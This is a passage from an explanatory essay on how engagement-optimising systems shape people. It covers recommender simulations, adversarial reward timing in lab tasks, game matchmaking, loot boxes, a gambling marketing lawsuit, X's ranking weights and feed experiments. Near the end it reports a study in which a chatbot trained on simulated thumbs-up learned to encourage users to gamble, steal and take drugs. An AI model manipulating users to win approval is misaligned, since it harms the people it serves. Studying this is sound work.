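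Simulations can't show how much real people change, because their designers decide how the simulated users change. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had programmed their users to become more moderate after seeing opposing views, showing right-wing articles to left-wing users would have lost clicks in both halves of the episode, and the learner would have had no reason to do it. Bail's finding is a reason to take their rule seriously, but it doesn't give the size of the effect per article, which determines whether the strategy gains more clicks than it loses within 30 recommendations.

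Finding the strategy was also much easier than it would be on a real service. The simulation had five kinds of user and three sources, only the recommendations changed users' minds, and the simple algorithm provably approaches the best policy for a small problem, given enough training. Large recommenders that do use reinforcement learning mostly rely on deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network and has no such guarantee. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the simpler method for its guarantee, because they wanted to know whether tampering was the best policy. They acknowledge that their work reveals less about how tampering would appear in practice. Sparr's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, was inspired by an earlier version of their paper. Sparr deliberately gave simulated recommenders incentives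 to shift political beliefs, but writes that the thesis is not meant to prove that such tampering is happening now, or even that current methods could achieve it.

There is a strong case that maximising responses creates an incentive to change users, and the argument needs only mild assumptions about people. How far real systems act on this incentive depends on how much recommendations change users and whether an algorithm can detect those changes among everything else that happens to them. Both have to be measured on real services.

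## Shaping behaviour with timed rewards and personal offers

Researchers can simulate users by fitting a model to records of real people's choices instead of inventing rules. If the model predicts people well enough, a second program can practise on it to learn which rewards change its choices, then use those rewards on people. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) reports tests of this method in three laboratory tasks.

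### Two networks and a fixed number of rewards

In the first task, a person repeatedly picks one of two squares on a screen. A smiley face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each choice, a program decides whether each square will pay. The program is meant to make the person pick one particular square, the target, as often as possible. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can control only their timing.

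The researchers began by fitting a model to people. They took the choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary reward schedules, and trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, to predict each choice. After every choice the network receives what the person picked and whether it paid, updates its memory, and gives a probability π for each square. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

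L = − Σ log πₜ(aₜ),

where aₜ is what the person actually chose on trial t, and the sum runs over all people and trials. Giving a probability of 0.9 to the choice the person made adds about 0.1 to the total, while giving it 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most. Nobody tells the network how people learn. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, had proposed such networks because the usual models make specific assumptions about learning and may fit real behaviour poorly.

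The researchers then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, against it. The adversary receives the first network's memory, the trial number and a count of the rewards the adversary has already assigned. It earns a point whenever the simulated person picks the target. A reward on one trial can affect choices many trials later, so the adversary learns to maximise its points over the whole session. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with people.

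157 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then played against the trained adversary. The first network tracked each person's choices, so the adversary always had a current estimate of what that person would do next. On average, people picked the target 70 per cent of the time, although both squares had the same number of rewards. The simulated people had picked it 76.4 per cent of the time.

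In simulated sessions, the adversary started with a run of rewards on the target. Once the person had settled on the target, it assigned the other square's rewards to trials on which the person was unlikely to pick that square. This used up those rewards without the person seeing them. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more often if the person picked the other square. One simulated person tended to try the other square once and go straight back to the target. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits.

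These tactics depend on a good model of the person. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learners, which use the simple algorithm from the polarisation simulation. With this adversary, Q-learners picked the target 73.4 per cent of the time, but the network fitted to people picked it only 58.1 per cent of the time.

The second task tested self-control. On each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, which appeared on a tenth of the trials. Having learned from 770 people's results, the adversary put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people did not become alert. The 139 people who faced its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order. The difference is modest, but the adversary could only choose when the rare shape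 appeared, and it received no information about the individual.

In the third task, a person plays ten rounds as an investor. Each round they receive 20 units and can send any part of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples what they send, and the trustee can return any part of the tripled amount. The adversary played the trustee, after training on a model of 232 people who had played with random repayments. One version, which aimed to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and returned nothing in the last round. Playing with 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

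Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method to train another version to make the two players' earnings equal, and it reduced the gap in a test with 155 people. If the investor sends 10 of 20 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third leaves each with 20. This version also made large repayments early on to encourage investment, so building trust was not in itself exploitative.

### Choice engineering

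The task with two squares comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). "Choice architecture" is the economist Richard Thaler's term for using psychological principles to steer people without changing the value of their options, for example by making one option the default. Dan and Loewenstein define choice engineering as shaping choices with quantitative models, and announced a competition to test which approach works better.

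Entrants had to assign 25 rewards to each of two options over 100 trials so that people would favour one of them, the target. A fixed schedule set every reward in advance, and about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such schedules were possible. An adaptive schedule could respond to each participant's earlier choices. Simulations in the competition's announcement showed how much a schedule's success can depend on a correct model of the learner. Q-learners chose the target 70 per cent of the time under an adaptive schedule designed for them, but only 52 per cent under one designed for a different model of learning.

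The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the winner, which used hand-written rules rather than a fitted model. The rules were based on the idea that people like to discover a pattern and dislike losing it. For the first 11 trials, every second click on the target earned a reward. After that, every third click did, then every fourth and every fifth, before the gaps shortened again. If a participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they committed to the target again. The rules placed the other option's rewards on trials when the target was also due to give one, or left them until the end.

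| Schedule | Who made the choices | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | Simulated Q-learners | 55% |
| Best fixed schedule for Q-learners | Simulated Q-learners | 64% |
| Adaptive schedule for Q-learners | Simulated Q-learners | 70% |
| Competition winners' best fixed schedule | People | about 64% |
| Competition winners' adaptive rules | People | 69.8% |
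| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary | People | 70% |

*Behind RaCaS*, the winners' own account of the competition, gives the figure for their fixed schedule and adds that it did about as well as the best fixed entry. The last two rows come from separate experiments, so they are not directly comparable. Still, a network trained on data from hundreds of people did no better than a few rules that two doctoral students worked out by testing schedules on themselves and their colleagues. A company that wants to steer people may not need a sophisticated model.

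Participants were trying to earn as much as they could, but under the winning rules they averaged about 25 rewards, no more than they would have got by clicking at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the options averaged 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. People who stuck with the pattern missed the rewards on the other option, so they had less reason to go back to it.

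A cent or two gives people little reason to think hard, and outside the laboratory they have other things to attend to. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice appears. The average effect of nudges was 0.04 standard deviations after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes, compared with 1.16 for the researchers' own rules. They concede that the controlled setting may limit how far their result generalises, but they think better-tuned rules could produce a larger effect.

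### Variable rewards and habits

Critics often compare apps to slot machines because both give rewards unpredictably. Psychologists distinguish a fixed-ratio schedule, which might reward every fifth response, from a variable-ratio schedule, which might reward one response in five on average, at irregular points. In B. F. Skinner's experiments with animals, variable ratios produced fast and steady responding. Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time also tends to last longer once the rewards stop. One likely reason is that the change is harder to notice. Someone who usually finds nothing new on half of their phone checks has little reason to conclude from one empty check that the rewards have stopped.

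The choice experiments do not support the stronger claim that people get hooked because rewards are unpredictable. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary used partial rewards, apparently to make its limited budget of rewards last. But the competition's winning rules worked by making rewards regular enough for people to track. Those rules also hid the other option's rewards, so their result does not isolate the effect of regularity. Isolating it would require comparing regular and irregular rewards with everything else the same.

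Persistence is also different from habit. In psychology, a habit is a response that a familiar cue triggers more or less automatically, and repetition in the same setting builds it. Lally and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to do something simple every day after the same cue, such as drinking water after breakfast. Where the researchers could fit a curve to the results, the behaviour took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it would get, with a range from 18 to 254. The volunteers were not rewarded at unpredictable moments. Irregular rewards may help to form a habit by bringing people back to an app often, but a session of 100 clicks cannot show whether this happens.

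### Matches, difficulty and paid chance in games

A video game company has many ways to time rewards, because it can decide how often a player wins. Matchmaking software usually pairs players of similar skill. *EOMM* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017), which describes research with the game company Electronic Arts, proposes choosing the pairs that keep the most people playing. The system predicts each player's risk of quitting from data such as recent wins and losses, adds the two players' risks for every possible pair, and picks the set of pairs with the lowest total.

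Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a woman who has lost three games in a row has a 6 per cent chance of quitting after another loss and a 2 per cent chance after a win. Her average risk of quitting is 4 per cent in an even match and 2.4 per cent against someone she would beat nine times in ten. The system therefore looks for a weaker opponent, preferably one who is unlikely to quit after losing. In simulations based on data from a real game, this approach kept more players than matching by skill did, but that does not show that any company uses it in a live game.

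Difficulty adjustment has been tested in live games. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue et al., 2017) modelled a game as a series of levels at which a player may win, try again or give up, and set the difficulty to maximise how long the player was likely to stay. In several Electronic Arts games, this raised engagement by up to 9 per cent and had a neutral effect on revenue. Players may have stayed because they enjoyed a better-judged game, but a player who finally beats a level can't tell whether she has improved or the software has made it easier.

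A loot box is a randomised reward that players pay for, such as a virtual chest that may contain a rare costume. If a box costs £2 and has a 1 per cent chance of containing the item a player wants, the average cost of getting it is £200. Half of players will have it after 69 boxes, at a cost of £138, but one in ten will still not have it after 229 boxes, at a cost of £458. Chance alone can therefore make spending very unequal, even among people who want the item equally.

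*Secondary analysis of loot box data* (Close and colleagues, 2021) pooled surveys of more than 7,000 loot box buyers and found that the top 5 per cent of spenders accounted for about half of the spending. People with more signs of problem gambling tended to spend more, but income had almost no relation to spending. Gambling profits appear to be similarly concentrated. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that 60 per cent of them came from the 5 per cent of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk of becoming so.

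These figures make it unlikely that the big spenders are mostly rich people with an expensive hobby, but they don't show that loot boxes cause gambling problems. People who already gamble heavily may be drawn to loot boxes, or impulsiveness may lead people to both. The surveys also rely on what people remember spending. Whether or not loot boxes cause gambling problems, companies have much the same incentive, because a system that maximises revenue will tend to favour whatever keeps the top 5 per cent paying.

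### A problem gambler and his betting company

Betting companies can time promotions the way the experimenters timed cents. Suppose a company trains a model to predict how much each customer will deposit after receiving a free bet. An occasional gambler may have a one in twenty chance of depositing £10, an average of 50p. A compulsive gambler may have an even chance of depositing £200, an average of £100. The model ranks the compulsive gambler first, even though its data contains no labels for addiction.

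An English lawsuit shows how much a company can record about such a customer, and how hard it is to establish how the marketing affected him. The claimant was a problem gambler whom the courts call RTM because they have withheld his name. His claim against the companies that traded as Sky Betting and Gaming starts in 2017, because time limits excluded earlier years. *Gambling with Consent* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) gives the end of the claim period as late 2018 or early 2019. According to the Insurance Journal (2025), his lawyer said he lost more than £45,000 with the company over almost ten years.

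RTM alleged that the company recorded what he did on its sites, followed his browsing and email activity with cookies, shared the information with other organisations and built a detailed profile of him. He said that it then sent him personalised marketing which fed his compulsion. The company accepted that it had placed cookies, processed his data and sent him direct marketing, but argued that he had consented and that it also had a legitimate interest in profiling him.

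The appeal judgment in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (Warby, 2026) gives the history of that consent. RTM activated his account in April 2017 and clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner. The company's records showed him opting in on 26 July, and marketing began two days later. He did not remember opting in, and the trial judge thought what he had done was largely a matter of speculation. In April 2018, the company's records showed him ticking four boxes to confirm that he had read and accepted new terms and a new privacy notice. He said he hadn't read the notice, and that if he ticked the boxes it was to make the material go away.

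The High Court ruled for RTM in January 2025. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had clicked to consent, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, so the company did not have valid consent. She considered it fair to call such marketing dangerous for a small minority of online gamblers.

The Court of Appeal set that ruling aside on 21 April 2026 because the test of consent is objective, according to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026). A company must prove that the customer did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It does not have to prove what the customer was thinking, and his vulnerability is irrelevant to whether he consented. The court rejected even the company's concession that vulnerability might matter if the company knew or ought to have known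 about it. It also held that profiling RTM for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, and that the trial judge was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to send him personalised marketing.

The Court of Appeal decided that the case must go back to the High Court, but RTM sought a further appeal. The UK Supreme Court gave him permission in part on 28 September 2026, in *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant) (2026)*. Among other things, he asks whether consent has a subjective element after all.

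In RTM's case, a company profiled a problem gambler and sent him marketing. The case does not establish that a model picked him out because he was vulnerable, or that the marketing made him lose more than he otherwise would have. The High Court had left remedies for later. One man's records would in any case be weak evidence that marketing increased his losses, because he might have received more promotions because he gambled more. A company could measure the effect by withholding promotions from a random group of customers and comparing their losses with those of other customers.

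A company's knowledge of its customers matters more in negligence claims. *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) reports that a ruling in the case of Luke Ashton narrowed the circumstances in which an operator counts as knowing about a customer's disorder. This could leave a gap where a company's software predicts very well what a customer will respond to, but the company does not legally know that he is ill.

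### How this differs from an ordinary discount

Shops have long rewarded repeat custom, and few people think a café manipulates customers by giving them a stamp card, though the card is also a reward schedule. It may well bring customers in more often, and they get a free coffee. If the café's app sends a voucher to people who seem about to stop coming, that is arguably just good service, and those who receive it are better off than those who don't.

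The experiments suggest that personal prediction influences choices less than reward timing that is the same for everybody. In the choice competition, the best fixed schedules used no information about the individual and moved people about 14 percentage points away from an even split. Adaptive rules moved them about 20 points. Personal data probably matters more where people differ a great deal, as gamblers do, because a company can use it to choose who gets the offer as well as when.

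Hidden timing is harder to defend as ordinary commerce. Someone with a stamp card knows the rule and can count the stamps. The people choosing between two squares were trying to learn which one gave more reward, and they reached a reasonable but false conclusion because the program had arranged for them to miss the evidence against it. This is manipulation on either of the main accounts, since the influence was hidden and worked by inducing a mistake. A player who wins after a losing streak may make a similar mistake if she credits her skill when the software had chosen an opponent she would beat.

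A discount, by contrast, can be honest and still do harm. If a betting company sends a free bet to a man who is trying to stop gambling, on the evening when he is most likely to give in, the offer contains no false statement, and the objection is to its timing. One way to test such an offer is to ask whether it would still work if it explained why he was receiving it that evening. The café's voucher passes this test, because it would work just as well with the café's reason printed on it.

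## What engagement-ranked feeds do to their users

The company behind a social media feed decides which posts people see and in what order. Most large platforms set that order by predicting how each person will react. Feeds ranked this way keep people on a service longer, and people would rather have spent some of that time elsewhere. The effect on what people think is smaller, and experiments have produced conflicting results about it.

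### How a feed orders posts

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that publishes parts of its ranking code. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) gives the core formula:

score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)).

P(action) is the probability that a particular person who sees the post will take a given action, such as liking it, replying to it or muting its author. A neural network estimates the probability of each action from what the person has done before. The software multiplies each probability by its weight, a number the company chooses, then adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first.

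X left the weights out of the May release but added them on 13 August 2026. The Russian trade-press report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending it in a private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an external link | 0.2 |
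| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Suppose a woman follows two people who have just posted. One has photographed his tomatoes. The other has written that people who grow their own vegetables are snobs. The model gives her a 10 per cent chance of liking the tomatoes and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying. For the insult, it gives her a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply. With these made-up probabilities, and every other action left out, the scores are:

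| Weight on replies | Tomatoes | Insult | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 + 0.005 = 0.055 | 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040 | Tomatoes |
| 5 (August 2026) | 0.050 + 0.025 = 0.075 | 0.020 + 0.100 = 0.120 | Insult |
| 13.5 (2023) | 0.050 + 0.068 = 0.118 | 0.020 + 0.270 = 0.290 | Insult |

The order of the posts reverses when the weight on replies exceeds 2, even though the woman and the posts are the same. The formula has no term for what she would write, so an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one.

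The negative weights can reverse the order again. If there is also a 0.2 per cent chance that she will choose "not interested" on the insult, its score at the August weights falls by 0.086, to 0.034, and the tomatoes come first. When the weights appeared, some users divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note the next day to correct them. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of other people's actions, and a like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report. The prospect of a report therefore typically subtracts less than half of what the prospect of a like adds.

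A reply weight ten times the like weight does not prove that X favours arguments, because if people like posts ten times as often as they reply, the two actions contribute equally on average. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has confirmed that the feed was once set to favour replies but says it no longer is, according to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*. The published weights alone can't settle whether he is right, but they do show that replies now count for less relative to reposts. When Twitter first published its weights in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets, as CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reported. A revision soon cut that to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, and by August 2026 it was 5. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*,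 a walk-through of the August code, explains that the reply weight is instead 20 for original posts when the poster and the user follow each other.

Ranking weights change often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an account of the code as it stood in early December 2026, Mick lists a weight of 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Mick also describes new labels for posts that seem to be fishing for replies. The labels are meant to stop those posts from earning points for replies, but Mick could not confirm that this restriction was live. The labels suggest that people had learned to write posts that would score well under the formula.

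In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan examined the 2023 release and was glad to find no sign that it counted users' pauses while scrolling. Narayanan argued that a feed that rewards pausing will promote things people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula, however, counts predicted viewing time, at 0.004 points a second.

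Narayanan pointed out that published code cannot show why a given post reached a given person without the trained models, which Twitter had withheld to protect users' privacy. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was harsher about an earlier 2026 release, saying that it offered a pretence of transparency and could not support an audit. The August release was fuller, but researchers still have to study users to find out how a feed affects them.

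### Staying longer and gaining less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that a platform with no profit motive, which aims to make users happy, can still go wrong because it judges their happiness by their behaviour. A company might defend engagement ranking by saying that people stay on services they like, and the model shows where that reasoning fails.

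Their example is a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

In the model, each user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", and scrolls through a series of items. Four quantities matter:

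- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective side, for as long as it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop.

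A user with no impulsive side would look at 1/(1 − q) items on average and then leave. With an impulsive side, she also looks at some items after she has had enough, until one comes along that doesn't draw her in. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These extra items give her nothing and each costs her W, so for a user who finds the service worth visiting,

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

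average net gain = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

The table below uses made-up values, with v̄ = 2 and W = 1.

| q | p | Items she wants | Extra items | Whole session | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 10 | 11.5 | 21.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Making the items harder to resist lengthens the user's sessions from 10 items to 19 but cuts her gain from 10 to 1. If the service instead offers more of what she really wants, her sessions grow to 20 items and her gain doubles. An engineer who looks only at session length would see nearly the same success in both cases.

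At p = 0.92 a visit leaves her worse off. Her reflective side decides whether to open the app and can foresee how the visit will go, so she stays away. Engagement rises steadily as the feed becomes more compelling, then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

The effect on users therefore depends on the kind of content the platform moves towards as it raises engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues also apply the model to design features such as automatic playback, which affects people differently depending on whether the videos are more like crisps or more like salad. A company therefore can't judge the feature separately from the videos it plays.

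The model treats the reflective side's judgement as what the person actually wants, which is disputable. Someone who meant to spend the evening reading but watched comedy clips instead may be glad of it the next morning. But the main conclusion depends only on the weaker assumption that people sometimes keep doing things they don't want to do.

### How much use comes from poor self-control

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how common this is. According to a later Brookings policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, they ran a randomised experiment in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, covering six major platforms.

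The experiment tested two interventions. One temporarily paid people to use social media less. They continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media today makes a person more likely to use it tomorrow. The other let people set limits on their own future screen time. People who had this option cut their use substantially, although someone with perfect self-control would not need such limits.

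Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results to calculate how much people would use social media if they had no self-control problems. They concluded that such problems cause 31 per cent of use.

The experiment measured the effects of the payments and limits directly, but the 31 per cent also depends on the economic model, since nobody can observe the same people with perfect self-control. The figure covers every reason for overuse, including boredom and the habit of reaching for a phone, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. It also doesn't imply that social media makes people worse off overall. In the table above, the user who looks at 14 items wants only 10 of them, so 29 per cent of her use is unwanted, but she still benefits on balance.

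Allcott and colleagues also found that people pay little attention to how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user whose reflective side foresees a bad visit and avoids it, but a user who underestimates how long she will stay may keep opening an app that does her more harm than good. The abrupt departures in their model might then come late or not at all, and the company would see no warning in its figures.

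### What the ranking selects and what users say they want

Researchers have studied people's self-control over how much they use a feed, and also whether ranking by engagement gives them the posts they would choose on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the posts Twitter's ranking selected with those users would have seen in chronological order, and asked the users about them.

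The ranking selected more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking had chosen. When Milli and colleagues reordered posts by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility decreased, but the new order may have had the drawback of showing more posts that agreed with users' existing views.

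A later study of 715 X users reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed each user on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. X's software, which selects the "For You" feed, was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them, compared with the feed of accounts the user had chosen to follow. The researchers attribute this to people reacting more to what they disagree with and the software treating those reactions as interest.

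Both studies fit the example of the tomatoes and the insult. They describe what the ranking shows people, not how it affects them, and a person can scroll past hostile posts for years without thinking any differently.

### Experiments that change the feed

To measure how feeds affect people, researchers have to give some of them a different feed at random and compare the groups. The best-known attempt is a group of studies that academics carried out with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler et al., 2026) summarises the main results. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. Other studies on Meta's platforms found that people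 saw a great deal of content from like-minded sources, but also found no effect on attitudes.

These results count against the view that ranked feeds are a main cause of political hostility. Two later experiments on X complicate the picture.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 participants install a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for a week in 2024. The extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up for some participants and down for others, and left the rest of the feed in place. The researchers measured affective polarisation, or how warmly or coldly people feel towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, people who saw more of these posts became about two points colder, and people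 who saw fewer became about two points warmer.

A change of two points out of a hundred is small, but it came after only a week. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the software removed nothing and that participants basically couldn't notice the reordering. The participants had agreed to be in a study, whereas ordinary users get no comparable warning when a company changes a ranking weight.

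In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking by randomly assigning active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paying them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 who finished. The researchers could do this without X's cooperation because X let users choose between the two feeds. About three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the ranking on and of switching it off.

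| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranking on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
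| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

The figures are differences in percentage points between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on their original feed. All the effects of switching the engagement-ranked feed on were statistically significant, while switching it off had no statistically significant effects. A small sample can't explain that difference, because the switching-off comparison had about three times as many participants.

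Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Switching the ranking on or off did not change which party people identified with, how they felt about the other party or how satisfied they were with their lives.

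Some participants also let a browser extension save the first hundred posts in each of their feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes on average, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The ranked feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7) and a larger share from political activists (27.3 per cent against 21.5). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1 per cent against 14.6), while its share of liberal posts was only slightly larger (33.0 per cent against 32.0).

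Users' choices about whom to follow help to explain why switching off the ranked feed had no effect. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people whom the experiment had moved to the ranked feed than for those who had never switched. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years has presumably followed many accounts in this way already, and returning to the chronological feed doesn't undo those choices.

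### Why the results differ

This could also explain the Meta results. The people who moved to a chronological feed in 2020 kept the friends, pages and groups they had collected under the ranked one, so much of any effect the ranking had on them may have happened before the study began. Gauthier and colleagues point out that studies in which people leave a platform do find political effects. Deactivating Facebook reduced polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In 2020, it lowered people's reported net votes for Trump, though that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

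The explanation is plausible but unproven for Facebook, because the Meta experiment tested only the effect of switching the ranking off. Even on X, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may be unusual. They were slightly older and better educated on average and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but people who choose to avoid a ranked feed may also react to it differently for reasons that no survey recorded.

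Whether a study finds an effect also depends on which outcome it measures. A study that measured only party identity would have found no effect of X's feed. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, published by the University of St.Gallen, the home institution of one of the researchers, suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Party identity and feelings about the other party have usually built up over many years, whereas most people had formed their views of the Trump investigations quite recently.

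Piccardi and colleagues changed feelings towards the other party in one week, while seven weeks of X's own ranking did not, probably because they changed specifically the posts that bear on those feelings. Switching from date order to X's ranking has many effects, including more entertainment, fewer news reports and more activists on both sides, and some of these may offset each other. The week-long experiment shows that the order of posts can affect hostility, but not that X's ranking as a whole makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would.

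The platforms and years also differ. Gauthier and colleagues stress that their results are specific to X in 2023 and may depend on the preferences of its owner, Elon Musk. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the company, so his ownership is probably not the whole explanation.

A more basic limit is that all of these experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people. When a participant moves to a chronological feed, her friends still see ranked feeds and pass on what they find there, and politicians, journalists and activists still write what the ranking formula rewards. If ranking makes public debate angrier by rewarding angry posts, both groups in the experiment are exposed to that anger, so comparing them will not reveal the effect. Detecting it would require changing the ranking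 for whole communities or countries and comparing them with others. The total effect of ranking could therefore be larger than these studies suggest. It could also be smaller, if people who lost one source of partisan content found another.

### Existing tastes and new ones

When a user's feed fills up with football, the ranking system may have detected that he already liked football, or months of football clips may have created the interest. His clicks look the same either way. The difference matters for manipulation because a feed that only detects existing tastes may waste his time or narrow what he sees, but it doesn't change what he wants.

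The comparisons by Milli and colleagues and by the Stanford group can detect only amplification, meaning that a ranked feed contains more of certain posts than an unranked one. They don't test whether ranking changes users' tastes or values.

Randomised experiments on X show that the feed changed its users, but the kind of change is less clear. The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, so the feed may have strengthened leanings that people already had. Similarly, someone who starts following an activist may have acquired a taste for that kind of commentary, or may always have liked it and only now discovered the account. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by later showing the same unfamiliar activists to users who had been given the ranked feed and users who had not. If those given the ranked feed were more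 willing to follow the activists, that would suggest a new taste.

The clearest evidence of a new want comes from the digital addiction experiment, in which people who had been paid to cut down on social media continued to want less of it afterwards. Their desire for social media itself changed, rather than their desire for any particular kind of post.

None of these experiments shows that a ranking system learned to change people because this increased engagement, as the simulated recommender did when it polarised its users. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking raised engagement and shifted opinions, but the shift could be a side effect of promoting popular posts. A direct test would retrain the system on users whose interests never change, which is possible only in a simulation. A company could run a partial test by checking whether its ranking shows people posts that lead to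 fewer clicks at first but more later.

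## Chatbots trained on user approval

Outside researchers can retrain a small chatbot to see how user approval changes its behaviour, which they can't do with a social media company's feed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies, and rewarded it for thumbs up from users who were all simulated by other language models. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging these simulated users to gamble, steal and take drugs.

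### Training on simulated thumbs

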